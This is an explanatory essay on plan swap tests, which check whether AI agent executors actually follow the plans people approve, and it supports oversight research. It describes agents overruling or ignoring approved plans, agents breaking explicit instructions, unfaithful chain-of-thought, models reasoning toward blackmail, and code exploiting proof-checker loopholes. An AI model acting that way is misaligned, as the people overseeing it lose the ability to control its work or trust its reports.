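# Swapping in alternative valid plans to test whether AI executors follow the plan they are given

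## What is a plan swap test, and what problem does it address?

A plan swap test checks whether an AI agent (a language model that works through a task by using software) follows the plan it receives. The tester replaces the plan with a different workable one, changes nothing else, and sees whether the agent's actions change to match.

Suppose an agent has to report a company's revenue for the last quarter, and a manager has approved a plan to open every invoice from that quarter and add up the amounts. A tester replaces that plan with another, which is to read the revenue total from the company's ledger. The books are in order, so both plans give the same figure, and the finished report doesn't show which method the agent used. The tester has to check the steps the agent took. The plan is guiding the agent's work if the agent adds up invoices under the first plan and reads the ledger under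 the second, but not if it opens invoices under both.

Each of those lookups is a *tool call*, a request by the model to an outside program, in this case the accounting database. An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its actions and observations on one task. A *plan* is a written sequence of steps or priorities for doing a task, and an *approved plan* is one that a person or an overseeing system has checked and accepted.

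### How a plan reaches the model that acts

Many agents split work between a *planner*, which writes the plan, and an *executor*, the model that carries it out by taking actions. The same underlying model can fill both roles, one after the other.

Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a web-browsing agent like this in *Plan-and-Act*. Their planner receives the user's request and the opening web page and writes a numbered list of steps, each with a short reason. It is instructed to describe what the agent should accomplish and to let the executor work out which buttons and boxes to use. In one example, the request was for the driving time from a hotel to an arena, and a map website was open. The planner wrote five steps: start the directions feature, enter the hotel, enter the arena, run the search, and read off the time. The executor turned the first step into a click on the directions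 icon, the next two into typing in two boxes, and the fourth into a click on the "Go" button.

At every turn this executor has four things in its input: the task, the plan, its own earlier actions and the current page. From these it produces one next action. The task is on that list, which matters a good deal here. An executor that has the request for a driving time in its input could find the time without using the plan at all, and supplying a plan does not close off that possibility. (In the full version of the system the planner also rewrites the plan after each action. A tester would have to control the rewrites too, or the planner might bring the original route back.)

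Executors of this type commonly work in a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe in *ReAct*. At time *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ, which contains everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks its next action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). They added a step that lets the model write thoughts between actions. A thought doesn't change the outside world, but it joins the context and so can affect later thoughts and actions.

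A plan enters the context in much the same way, as more text. If *p* is the approved plan, *p*′ the substitute and *c* the rest of the context, a plan swap test compares π(*a* | *p*, *c*) with π(*a* | *p*′, *c*). If the two are equal for every action, the choice between those plans makes no difference at that point in the task. The comparison is cleanest at a single decision, because once two runs diverge, their later observations also differ and *c* is no longer the same for both.

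Nothing in this loop forces the executor to act on the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the plan "advisory" for this reason, and adds that its influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate in the context. Developers can build in some enforcement. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a generic step-by-step executor, which only has the plan as context, with executors whose program code fixes how the work proceeds. Such code can guarantee that step two comes after step one, but not that the model does what step two describes.

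### What approval is worth

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) argue that a separate plan makes the task clearer to the user with less mental effort, shows in advance how the agent will do the work, and makes it easier for the user to step in. They had in mind everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments, where a mistake costs money.

Companies that sell coding agents have made plan approval a standard feature. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode in which the model explores a project and writes a plan, but in most sessions cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can then check each edit by hand or switch to an "auto mode" that skips routine permission requests. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run. According to the documentation, it blocks actions that go beyond the user's request,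 target unrecognized infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile content. The documentation does not list departure from the approved plan as a reason to block an action. If a manager approved a plan to read the invoices and the executor read the ledger instead, it would still be working on the manager's request, and a reviewer using those criteria would have no obvious reason to stop it.

xAI's *Plan Mode*, the guide to a rival coding agent, describes a similar arrangement. Before the plan is approved, the agent's editing tools work only on the plan file. Afterwards, the session returns to its earlier permission setting, which may approve everything.

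The approval screen can be the last point at which a person looks closely at how the agent will do the job. Approving a plan gives that person control over the process only if the plan determines what the executor does.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that several treated the agent's plan as a faithful stand-in for its work, checking the plan instead of reviewing the code. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." Few watched their agents work in any detail. The sample is small and 12 of the 17 worked at one company, so the study can't show how common this reliance on plans is.

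Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) spoke to ten software practitioners for *Waypoint* and concluded that an accepted plan "does not bind its implementation." One practitioner had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code. Another barely reviewed finished code, reasoning that the plan had already covered it.

Checking the result is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't always show whether the executor followed the plan. Suppose a manager doubts the ledger and asks for the invoices to be added up as an independent check. If the executor copies the total from the ledger instead, its figure will match the ledger even if the ledger is wrong. If the ledger is right, the figure will be correct, but the manager will wrongly believe it came from the invoices.

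A good result doesn't show how an agent reached it. As Oota and colleagues point out, an agent may reach the goal by a deliberate plan, by an inefficient route, by memorization (the model met the solution in its training data) or by chance. A bad result is also ambiguous, because the executor may have faithfully followed a poor plan. A study by He and colleagues found that plausible but wrong plans can mislead users into trusting an agent. A plan swap test doesn't address that problem, because it tests only whether the executor follows the plan. Whoever approves the plan still has to judge its quality.

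### Why watching ordinary runs is not enough

Comparing an executor's trajectory with the approved plan shows when the executor departs from the plan. But matching steps don't prove that it followed the plan, because it might have taken those steps anyway.

An executor's *default behavior* is what it does when it has no plan. Suppose three executors are given the revenue task. One follows whatever plan it receives. The other two are insensitive to the plan and act on their defaults, one by adding up invoices and the other by reading the ledger.

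| Executor | Tool calls under the invoice plan | Tool calls under the ledger plan | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | Invoices | Ledger | Same |
| Always adds up invoices | Invoices | Invoices | Same |
| Always reads the ledger | Ledger | Ledger | Same |

If only the invoice plan is used, the executors in the first two rows are indistinguishable. An overseer could watch a thousand ordinary runs, find every step in place, and still not know which executor was running. Switching to the ledger plan immediately shows which one it is.

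This overlap between plan and habit is probably common, since planners tend to write sensible plans and executors have learned sensible ways of working. The five steps for finding a driving time are roughly what anyone would do on a map website. Liu and colleagues studied programming agents whose standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a fix and validate it. Programmers have worked that way for years, and models trained on programming have absorbed much of the routine. Without a plan, these agents fall back on workflows from their training. When an agent's trajectory matches the standard plan, the plan may have caused the match, or the agent may have followed a habit that comes from the same source as the plan. A *plan compliance score*, which measures how closely one trajectory matches one plan, can't distinguish between these explanations.

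*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple example of an agent that can look up two records, A and B, in either order. The agent reads A first when the plan puts A first or when it has no plan, but it reads B first when the plan puts B first. An observer who saw only the A-first plan, or compared it only with no plan, could easily conclude that the agent largely ignores plans. In fact, its choice depends entirely on the plan whenever it has one.

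### The two kinds of swap

A *plan swap* replaces the plan the executor sees and keeps the rest of its input (the request, tools, records and starting point) the same. Nothing in the input marks the new plan as a substitute. Language models vary from run to run, so one changed trajectory proves little and testers run the executor repeatedly under each plan. The *swap effect* is the change in how often the executor chooses an action when one plan replaces another.

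The replacement can be an *alternative valid plan*, a different plan that would also complete the task, such as the ledger plan. Because the replacement works, the executor has no good reason to reject it, as it might have with a faulty plan. The correct result is also the same for the original plan and the replacement.

The replacement can also be a *neighboring-task plan*, a workable plan for a similar but different task in the same setting. For the revenue request, this might be a plan for finding the quarter's expenses by adding up the supplier bills in the same database. For the map request, it might be a plan for finding the walking time between the same hotel and arena. The plan now conflicts with the request, so following it changes the answer as well as the steps. In the revenue example, an executor that gives the plan priority will report expenses, while one that gives the request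 priority will report revenue, perhaps with some detours. The first is not obviously better, since a careful bookkeeper given those instructions would stop and ask which was meant. This kind of swap measures how much weight the executor gives the plan relative to the request, and refusing to follow the plan is not always a fault.

### Why the question arises in training

An executor could learn to neglect its plan without anyone intending it. Developers often train agents with an *outcome reward*, a training signal that depends only on the end result. In the revenue case, the reward is for the correct figure. An executor that is given the invoice plan but reads the ledger gets the same reward as one that adds up the invoices, and if the ledger route is shorter and less error-prone, it may get the reward more often. This reward does not penalize following the plan, and may well encourage it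 when the plan helps the executor succeed. Experiments are needed to show whether training with an outcome reward weakens plan-following in practice.

The Plan-and-Act system illustrates a related difficulty with selecting training examples by their results. To produce extra training data, Erdogan and colleagues had one model attempt web tasks and kept the attempts that a scoring model judged successful. Another model then wrote plans to fit the recorded actions. An executor trained on these examples could learn to take its next step from the plan, or it could learn the habits of the model that attempted the tasks. Either would reproduce the examples equally well, and the executor's actions would differ only when it received a plan that departed from those habits.

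## Why swap in a working plan instead of a faulty one or none at all?

A tester could more simply check whether an executor uses its plan by planting an error in the plan and seeing whether the result goes wrong, or by deleting the plan and seeing whether anything changes. Researchers have tried both, mostly on the reasoning that models write for themselves. But with either test, an executor that uses its plan can appear to ignore it.

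### What a planted error leaves open

Suppose the quarter in the revenue task runs from April to June, and a tester gives the executor a faulty plan to add up the invoices from April to July. If the executor's figure includes July, the plan clearly influenced it. A correct figure is harder to interpret, because the executor may have ignored the plan, or it may have read the plan and corrected the mistake.

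The plan to read the total from the ledger has no errors, so an executor that gets this plan and adds up invoices anyway can't have been correcting a mistake. That rules out one of the two explanations. The table shows what a tester can conclude in each case.

| | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the new plan as written | Faulty plan: the error happened not to matter. Working plan: the executor followed the plan. | Faulty plan: the executor followed the plan and missed the error. Working plan: it followed the plan but slipped along the way. |
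| Did something else | Faulty plan: it ignored the plan, or read it and corrected the error. Working plan: it ignored the plan or overruled it. | Faulty plan: it ignored the plan and made its own mistake, or tried to correct the error and failed. Working plan: it ignored or overruled the plan and went wrong, or tried to follow it and couldn't. |

Capable executors usually get the right answer, so one that departs from its plan will mostly still produce a correct result. If the plan is faulty, that result could come from an executor that read the plan carefully and noticed the fault, or from one that never read it. If the plan works, the executor may have ignored it or may have considered and overruled it. Either way, the approved plan did not decide how the executor did the work.

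In an invented example, a tester runs three executors 100 times each under each plan. The literal executor carries out every plan exactly as written. The careful executor follows plans but fixes obvious mistakes. The plan-blind executor ignores plans and always adds up the quarter's invoices.

| Executor | Correct figures under the April–July plan | Correct figures under the ledger plan | Runs that used the ledger under the ledger plan |
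|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 4 | 97 | 98 |
| Careful | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| Plan-blind | 95 | 95 | 2 |

The careful and plan-blind executors get the same score under the faulty plan. Reading their trajectories would do little to tell them apart, since both open the invoices for April, May and June. Only the literal executor appears to use its plan, and it is the one a manager would least want to employ. Under the ledger plan, the figures are almost no help, but the tool calls separate the careful executor from the plan-blind one by 96 runs to 2.

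An overseer may well want to know whether an executor catches mistakes, and faulty plans are still useful for testing that, but it is a different question from whether the executor follows a sound plan.

### Earlier tests that planted errors

The method comes from research on *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether that text leads to the answer or only accompanies it. They replaced one step with a mistaken version, had the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. The answer changed roughly half the time on a set of algebra problems and about 7% of the time on easy grade-school science questions.

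Lanham and colleagues argued that a changed answer means the model is probably not ignoring its reasoning, though they did not treat any one of their tests as conclusive. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence. The model got 96% of the easy science questions right with no written reasoning, and a model that knows the material that well could answer without using the reasoning, but it could also notice a planted mistake.

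Models sometimes notice planted errors. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, altered a number in correct solutions to math word problems, let the model that had written each solution continue, and sorted the responses by hand. Sometimes the model pointed out the error and fixed it, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning any error. All three models in the main comparison (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B) recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. The score on a planted-error test therefore depends partly on how obvious the error is, which has little to do with how much the model relies on the text.

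Sorting the responses as Yee and colleagues did resolves some of the ambiguity, but it is slow because they could not get a language model to sort them accurately. Sorting also can't settle cases where the model doesn't mention an error, since it could have noticed the error and fixed it without comment. An executor that produces only tool calls would leave no comments to sort.

A more recent test has a more severe version of the same problem. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, audited an agent built on GPT-4o by replacing its first reasoning step with a statement that contradicted it. The agent then regenerated the rest of its reasoning, and a second model judged how similar the new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counted an unchanged answer as a violation, meaning that the agent's reasoning had not driven its answer. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science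 and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the inserted step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave essentially its original answer.

Khanzadeh concludes that much of the agent's reasoning is theater. But the same paper reports that in its later steps the agent often identified the contradiction and returned to its original view. Such an agent has responded to the inserted step, yet it gets the same score as one that ignored it. The low rate for mathematics could mean that the agent depends more on its written steps there, or that it finds a false step harder to recognize than a false claim about the climate. It is also unclear how many answers these rates are based on, since the paper describes a set of 500 queries but later refers to an audit of 30 reasoning traces.

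A planted error can also mislead in the opposite direction, by changing the answer for a trivial reason. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, worked with written solutions to grade-school math problems, which typically end with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by 76 percentage points. When the solutions kept the rest of their reasoning but not the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Larger models did this much less. Still, if a faulty plan states a wrong figure, an executor might repeat it without following any of the steps.

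Planted text can also fail to have an effect because it doesn't fit. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models reasoning their way toward blackmail in a fictional scenario, and inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Handwritten sentences made little difference to how often the models blackmailed. Sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. The handwritten ones often read as out of place, and the models ignored them or quickly overrode them.

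This is a reason to use a substitute that the planner could plausibly have written. A working plan can meet that condition, but a plan with a blunder in it often doesn't. The parallel is loose, though, because a sentence from another source would be unusual in the middle of a model's own reasoning, whereas an executor always gets its plan from elsewhere.

### Why deleting the plan can show so little

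Deleting the plan avoids planted errors, but it only compares the executor's behavior under the plan with its default behavior. If the two are the same, deleting the plan changes nothing, even if the executor would have switched to the ledger when a plan called for it. Li and colleagues warn about this default trap.

Garcia states a similar condition for tests of written reasoning. Let acc be the model's accuracy with the reasoning in its input, and acc₀ its accuracy with the question alone. If acc − acc₀ is close to zero, the model can answer from the question, and its resistance to corrupted reasoning can't show whether it uses the reasoning it is given. A tester therefore has to measure acc₀ before interpreting any other result. No-plan runs provide the same kind of baseline in a plan swap test, but they are a poor test by themselves.

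The default behavior needs care even as a reference point, because Li and colleagues found that it could depend on details as incidental as the order of a list of records. Removing part of a plan can also have a larger effect than removing all of it. When Liu and colleagues cut either the bug-reproduction step or the validation step from their programming agents' standard plan, the agents did worse than with no plan. With no plan, the agents could fall back on habits that included those steps. The incomplete plan seems to have drawn them away from those habits, so the agents were responding to plans more than the effect of removing the whole plan would suggest.

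In an older experiment, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) replaced an agent's guidance with empty phrases. Their paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, used AlfWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores such as finding an apple and putting it on a side table. The agent normally starts with two worked examples, each with a list of actions and some thoughts about what to do next. They replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" and left the actions unchanged.

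| Model | Success with the original thoughts | Success with the empty phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 30% |

Three of the four models did about as well or better without the real thoughts, and Verma and colleagues concluded that the content of the thoughts did not cause the agents' success. The fourth, Claude Opus, lost almost half of its successes, which does not fit that conclusion well.

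However, the examples still contained every action needed for that type of chore, so the agent could learn the method from the actions without the thoughts. When the researchers took both examples from a different type of chore, success fell to between 0 and 6.6%. The agents were relying heavily on the examples, and the empty phrases had removed only one of two descriptions of the method. Real executors may likewise be able to work out a sensible method without the plan, using the request, the tools and the model's training. Verma and colleagues also edited examples rather than a plan for the chore at hand, and because they measured success, their results would not have shown a change in the agent's route that left success unaffected.

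### When the executor prefers another way

A working substitute contains no real error, but an executor may still have a reason not to follow it. If the invoice plan takes sixty lookups and the ledger takes one, an executor might read the invoice plan, judge it wasteful and use the ledger instead. It would have considered the plan and rejected it.

Behavior like this is hard to interpret from the record of a run. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe an agent that bypasses a calculator it is required to use. If the agent can do the sum correctly without the calculator, it may have decided that the calculator was unnecessary, or the instruction may have had no effect on it. They also describe an airline agent that correctly canceled a customer's two duplicate bookings and got full marks for the outcome. The record doesn't show why this agent repeatedly messaged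 the customer in the same turn as a tool call, which its instructions explicitly prohibited.

The distinction may not matter much to the manager who approved the plan, because the plan didn't control the work in either case. It matters more to a developer who wants to fix the problem. An executor that overrules plans to save effort might improve if the plan explained why the longer method was necessary, but explanations won't help an executor that doesn't use the plan at all.

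A tester can reduce the doubt by choosing two plans that take about the same effort, which removes the obvious reason to prefer one. For instance, each plan could have the executor read the total from a different report, with both reports equally reliable and one lookup away. The tester should also swap in both directions, since an executor that always uses the ledger would get a perfect score if it were tested only with the ledger plan.

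Runs without a plan then show what the executor tends to do by default. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an executor reads the ledger in 90 of 100 runs with no plan and in 50 of 100 under the invoice plan. It disregards the invoice plan half the time, but the plan still changes what it does in about 40 runs. If it read the ledger 90 times under the invoice plan too, there would be no sign that the plan influenced it.

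Some doubt remains because the tester can equalize the number of lookups, but not everything else that might make the executor prefer one route. For example, its training may have biased it toward one kind of source. Li and colleagues caution that two records an agent may read in either order need not be equally valuable or equally easy to read. An executor that reads the ledger 90 times whether or not it is given the invoice plan could, in principle, have considered and rejected that plan in every run.

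Matching the effort two plans require also makes the test easier to pass. A slight influence is enough to decide between two equally good routes, so an executor might follow every plan in a matched test and still abandon one that requires sixty lookups. The manager who wants the invoices added up as an independent check on the ledger needs it to follow that kind of plan. Matched pairs are the right place to start because they show whether the plan has any influence. To find out whether the executor still follows the plan when it is inconvenient, a tester also needs unequal pairs, although a failure there is harder to interpret.

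### Responding to a plan and using it internally

A plan swap test can show that an executor's actions respond to the text of its plan. It does not by itself show that the model represents the plan internally and works from that representation. Li and colleagues claim only that actions respond to the text, and state that their measure "does not identify latent plan use." Macar and colleagues make a similar distinction for written reasoning, which can affect what a model does without explaining its internal workings.

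*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested both kinds of influence in one open model, gpt-oss-20b. The model moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then chose to go left, right, up or down.

They first edited the text by pairing the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. On average, the model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the grid 0.13 to 0.17. In a second experiment, they added one sentence to the model's own reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. This switched the model's choice every time if it had been less than 70% inclined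 toward the move it originally made, and in 62.5% of cases even if it had been at least 95% inclined. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

Then they edited the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They chose the activations over the last dozen or so words and word fragments of the reasoning, which gave a good indication of how decided the model was. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a push of the same size in a random direction. When they replaced all of these activations with those from another decision, the model switched to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

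| Edit | Cases in which the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| One sentence naming the second-choice move | 62.5–100%, depending on how decided the model was |
| Activations pushed toward a move | 3.6% |
| Activations pushed in a random direction | 3.6% |
| All activations at that place replaced | 20.8% |

The large effect of a single sentence seems to conflict with Macar and colleagues' finding that handwritten insertions do little. One likely reason is that Okcu and colleagues required a move immediately after the inserted sentence, while Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, which gave it a chance to recover. An executor has even more chances, since it usually takes many actions after it first reads its plan. The grid results therefore show that text can redirect a model's next choice, but not how long the effect lasts.

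The model may still use what it represents there, even though the internal edits had a weak effect. Okcu and colleagues point out that they tried only certain edits in certain parts of one model, and they had no edit already known to work in that model to check their method against. By contrast, *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that pushing activations along a direction linked to tool use changed whether models called a tool.

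The study's title refers to a different measurement, which bears on what a tester could learn by looking inside an executor. From the activations, Okcu and colleagues estimated where the model took itself to be and whether it had the key. From its choices they inferred how much it valued each situation. Let V(*a*) be the expected value of move *a* given those estimates. If the model actually makes move *m*, the belief-action gap is

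gap = maxₐ V(*a*) − V(*m*),

which is how much worse the chosen move is than the best available one, by the model's own estimated lights. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning first and 0.268 when it reasoned. Its moves fitted its apparent beliefs better after reasoning, even though its position was harder to read from its activations by then. In three cases the model walked into a wall that it correctly reported when the researchers asked about it separately.

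A model can thus have information available and not act on it. Finding the approved plan encoded in an executor's activations, or getting the executor to recite it on request, wouldn't show that the executor was following it. A faint internal trace also doesn't prove that the plan has stopped mattering. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) found that keeping the plan in context strongly changed a Llama model's internal computation right after the plan, but much less one action later. The paper notes that this drop "does not mean that the model erased the plan."

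An overseer who mainly wants to know whether approving a different plan leads to different actions can find out with a swap test, without looking inside the model. Internal evidence would help predict what the executor will do in untested situations. For example, an executor might go to the ledger because it is working through the plan's steps, or only because the word "ledger" appears in its input. Either executor would pass a simple swap between the two revenue plans, but only the second would go to the ledger if the plan said to add up the invoices and leave the ledger alone.

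## How is a fair alternative plan built?

A substitute plan should complete the same task as the approved plan and differ from it only in the respect that the tester wants to study. Building such a pair takes six steps:

1. Find a task that has at least two working routes.
2. Write a plan for each route.
3. Carry out both plans and confirm that they reach the same end state.
4. Match the plans in everything except the route.
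5. Fix the plans and the scoring rules before the first test run.
6. Assign the plans to runs at random.

Finalizing the plans early prevents the tester from rewording one until the executor happens to follow it. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark for how directly agents find the information they need, takes a similar precaution. Every run records a digital fingerprint of the task it used, and repairing a task invalidates the earlier runs on it.

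Random assignment guards against changes over time. If all the invoice-plan runs took place on Monday and all the ledger-plan runs on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model could look like an effect of the plan. Li and colleagues protected against this by shuffling plans, models and repeat runs together.

### Where a second route can come from

The simplest swap changes the order of the steps. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent making a slide presentation about the year's most popular movie. The agent has four tools, which create the presentation file, look up the movie rankings, fetch a movie's details, and turn those details into slides. It has to look up the rankings before it can fetch the details, and it needs both the details and the file to make the slides. But it can create the file at any point before making the slides, so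 there are three valid orders if it makes one call at a time. (The paper counts five because its agent can also make calls simultaneously.) A tester could write one plan that creates the file first and another that creates it just before the slides.

Planning researchers call this a *partially ordered plan*, which specifies only which steps must come before which others. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 2011; first published in 1998) defines it as a pair ⟨*A*, ≺⟩, where *A* is a set of actions and *a* ≺ *b* means that *a* must come before *b*. The plan is valid only if every complete ordering that respects ≺ achieves the goal. So if a tester lists the dependencies correctly, every permitted ordering is an alternative valid plan. Yu and colleagues identified the dependencies between tools by hand and had a program generate all the orderings.

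Dependencies between steps are easy to miss. In Bäckström's example, a factory assembles a toy car by mounting a top and a set of wheels on a chassis. Either can go on first, but each is mounted at its own workstation, so a plan that reverses the two mounting steps must also reorder the steps that move the chassis. Both orders take 29 time units if the factory does one thing at a time, but mounting the top first is much faster if it can do several things at once, because the tires can be inflating in the meantime. Similarly, two orders of tool calls could take the same time for an agent that makes one call at a time but different times for an agent that makes several at once.

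A swap can also change the source or tool, as when the ledger replaces the invoices. Classical planning has a test for such replacements based on *causal links*, each of which connects a step that makes a condition true to a later step that needs it. For example, a lift's arrival at a floor lets a passenger board there. The new plan is valid if every condition a step needs is supplied by such a link and no step in between makes that condition false.

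Noor and Siddiqui (2024), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, describe a nine-action plan in which one lift carries two passengers. They then replace the steps for one passenger with steps that use a second lift, already waiting on that passenger's floor, which shortens the plan to seven actions. Both plans work, but they would be a poor pair for a swap test because an executor might use the second lift just to save effort. To remove that advantage, the tester would have to start the second lift farther away.

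Two plans can also meet the same specification with different methods. Bubble sort orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighboring items, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the parts and combines them. Both produce the same sorted list, so a tester has to read the code to see which method the executor used.

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write 77 classical algorithms with machine-checkable proofs that the code was correct. A language model also judged whether the code used the requested algorithm. In the programming language Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash passed the proof check on 55.8% of the problems but both checks on only 40.3%. Some rejected programs exploited loopholes in the proof checker, and others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A method swap therefore needs two methods that the executor can carry out about equally well. Otherwise, an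 executor that falls back on the easier method may seem to be ignoring its plan.

Finally, plans can divide the work into different subtasks. An executor can calculate a company's second-quarter revenue by adding up the revenue for April, May and June, or by adding up that quarter's revenue from each sales office. The totals match as long as every sale belongs to exactly one month and one office. The difference is visible in the tool calls, which filter the records by month under one plan and by office under the other.

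### Measuring how far apart two plans are

Research on *diverse planning*, which aims to offer a user several distinct plans to choose from, has produced ways to measure the difference between plans. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, compare plans by their actions, by the states they pass through, and by their causal links. If *A*(*p*) is the set of actions in plan *p*, the action distance is

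δ(*p*, *p*′) = 1 − |*A*(*p*) ∩ *A*(*p*′)| / |*A*(*p*) ∪ *A*(*p*′)|,

which is the share of all the actions in either plan that the two plans don't have in common. It is 0 if they use the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. Two three-action plans that share two actions have four different actions between them, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

The two slide-presentation plans have an action distance of 0, because they use the same four actions and the formula ignores order. Their causal links are also the same, so only the state distance distinguishes them. To calculate it, a tester lists what is true in each plan after each call and applies the same formula to the two lists. The state distance is the average of the results.

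| After call | File created first | File created just before the slides | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File | Rankings | 1 |
| 2 | File, rankings | Rankings, details | 2/3 |
| 3 | File, rankings, details | File, rankings, details | 0 |
| 4 | File, rankings, details, slides | File, rankings, details, slides | 0 |

The average is 5/12, or about 0.42. A tester who screened candidate pairs by action distance alone would throw out every order swap.

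These formulas also don't measure how much a difference matters to the person who approved the plan. Replacing the ledger with invoices and replacing one calculator with another can add equally to the action distance, though a manager would care only about the first change. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) argues that a measure should use the same information a human modeler would use to tell plans apart.

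How soon the plans diverge also matters. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, count the opening actions that two plans share. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid can move up four times before an observer can tell which of two goals it is heading for. For a swap test, the best count is zero, because the executor's first call then distinguishes the plans. If both plans must begin the same way, for instance by looking up a customer's account, the tester can complete those steps in advance, put the results in the executor's context, and then supply the plan. Li and colleagues did this for some of their tasks.

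### Confirming that both plans work

A plan can look reasonable and still be wrong. In *A Pair Programming Framework for Code Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write two plans for a programming puzzle. The puzzle asks how many numbers must be inserted into a sequence so that no number is larger than its position. In the sequence 1, 3, 4, both the 3 and the 4 are one too large. The first plan added up the excesses and gave two. The second took the largest excess and gave one, which is correct because inserting a 2 after the 1 fixes both. Repeated attempts to repair the code written from the first plan failed.

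To check that a plan works, a script or a person should make exactly the calls in it. Giving the plan to the executor isn't a safe check, because an executor that ignores plans could succeed by its own route even if the plan is broken. *DetourBench* has a comparable safeguard, in which a program searches for the shortest route through each task and then replays it in the environment the agents use.

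The tester then compares the end states. In τ-Bench, a benchmark of conversations between agents and customers, a reference sequence of tool calls defines a target state, and any other sequence that leads to an equivalent state is also correct (*A Matter of TASTE*, 2026). *OpenApps* (2025), which tests agents on simulated apps, compares the app's complete state with the target instead of checking only for the requested change. A complete comparison would catch a plan that reports the right revenue but also marks every invoice as paid.

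Some differences between the two plans' results shouldn't count. An access log will always differ, because the plans read different records. Li and colleagues left web-access logs out of the comparison in their tasks based on the messaging service Slack, though they did count it as a change when an email was marked as read. Written answers may also differ only in format. During the construction of *DetourBench*, exact text matching wrongly failed 38 of 61 inspected runs because equivalent citations were formatted differently.

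### Matching the two plans

Even when both plans work, the test can give a misleading result if the plans differ in other ways or if the executor's actions don't show which one it followed.

| Condition | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Similar effort and chance of success | That the executor ignores plans, when it rejected a slow one or couldn't complete a hard one |
| Similar length and wording | That it follows the route described, when it was responding to a more detailed or forceful text |
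| Same apparent authority | That it follows the plan's content, when it was obeying whichever plan had the manager's name on it |
| Early point of divergence | That it ignored the new plan, when the run failed before the plans differed |
| Distinct tool calls | That the plan made no difference, when one search returned both sources |
| At least one plan that departs from the default | That it followed the plan, when it was acting from habit |

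The last condition can fail even when the two plans differ, because one fixed habit can cover the steps of both. For example, an executor that always opens both the invoices and the ledger to compare them would complete the steps of either plan without needing to read it. The tester could detect this habit by running the executor with no plan, and could then add to each plan an instruction to use only the source it names.

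Matching the wording of two plans is hard. Li and colleagues reviewed 72 plan pairs for one group of tasks and revised 53 of them. In other pairs they found contradictions and leftover language about the order of steps. For example, if a travel plan now puts the return flight first but a later sentence still says "after checking the outbound flight," the executor cannot follow both. *DetourBench* built pairs of tasks meant to differ in only one respect, then checked them for other differences. In two categories 83 of 85 pairs passed, but in two others all 142 failed.

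Even neutral text can influence an executor. Li and colleagues gave models the general guidance from a plan without saying which record to read first. In the airline tasks, this made one model 26.7 percentage points more likely to choose a particular record than with no plan. The two plans should therefore be identical except for the swapped part.

### Editing a phrase or writing a whole new plan

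The most controlled way to make a pair is to edit only one phrase of the approved plan. Li and colleagues changed a single stretch of text in each pair, sometimes only one word, as when "ratings" became "prices" in a plan for choosing a hotel. If the executor's behavior then changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the edit must have caused the difference.

Editing one phrase can change which source the plan names or which item comes first. But a new method usually affects several steps, so a one-phrase edit would leave the rest of the plan describing the old method. Such an edit is also a narrow test, because an executor could respond to the edited words and ignore the rest of the plan.

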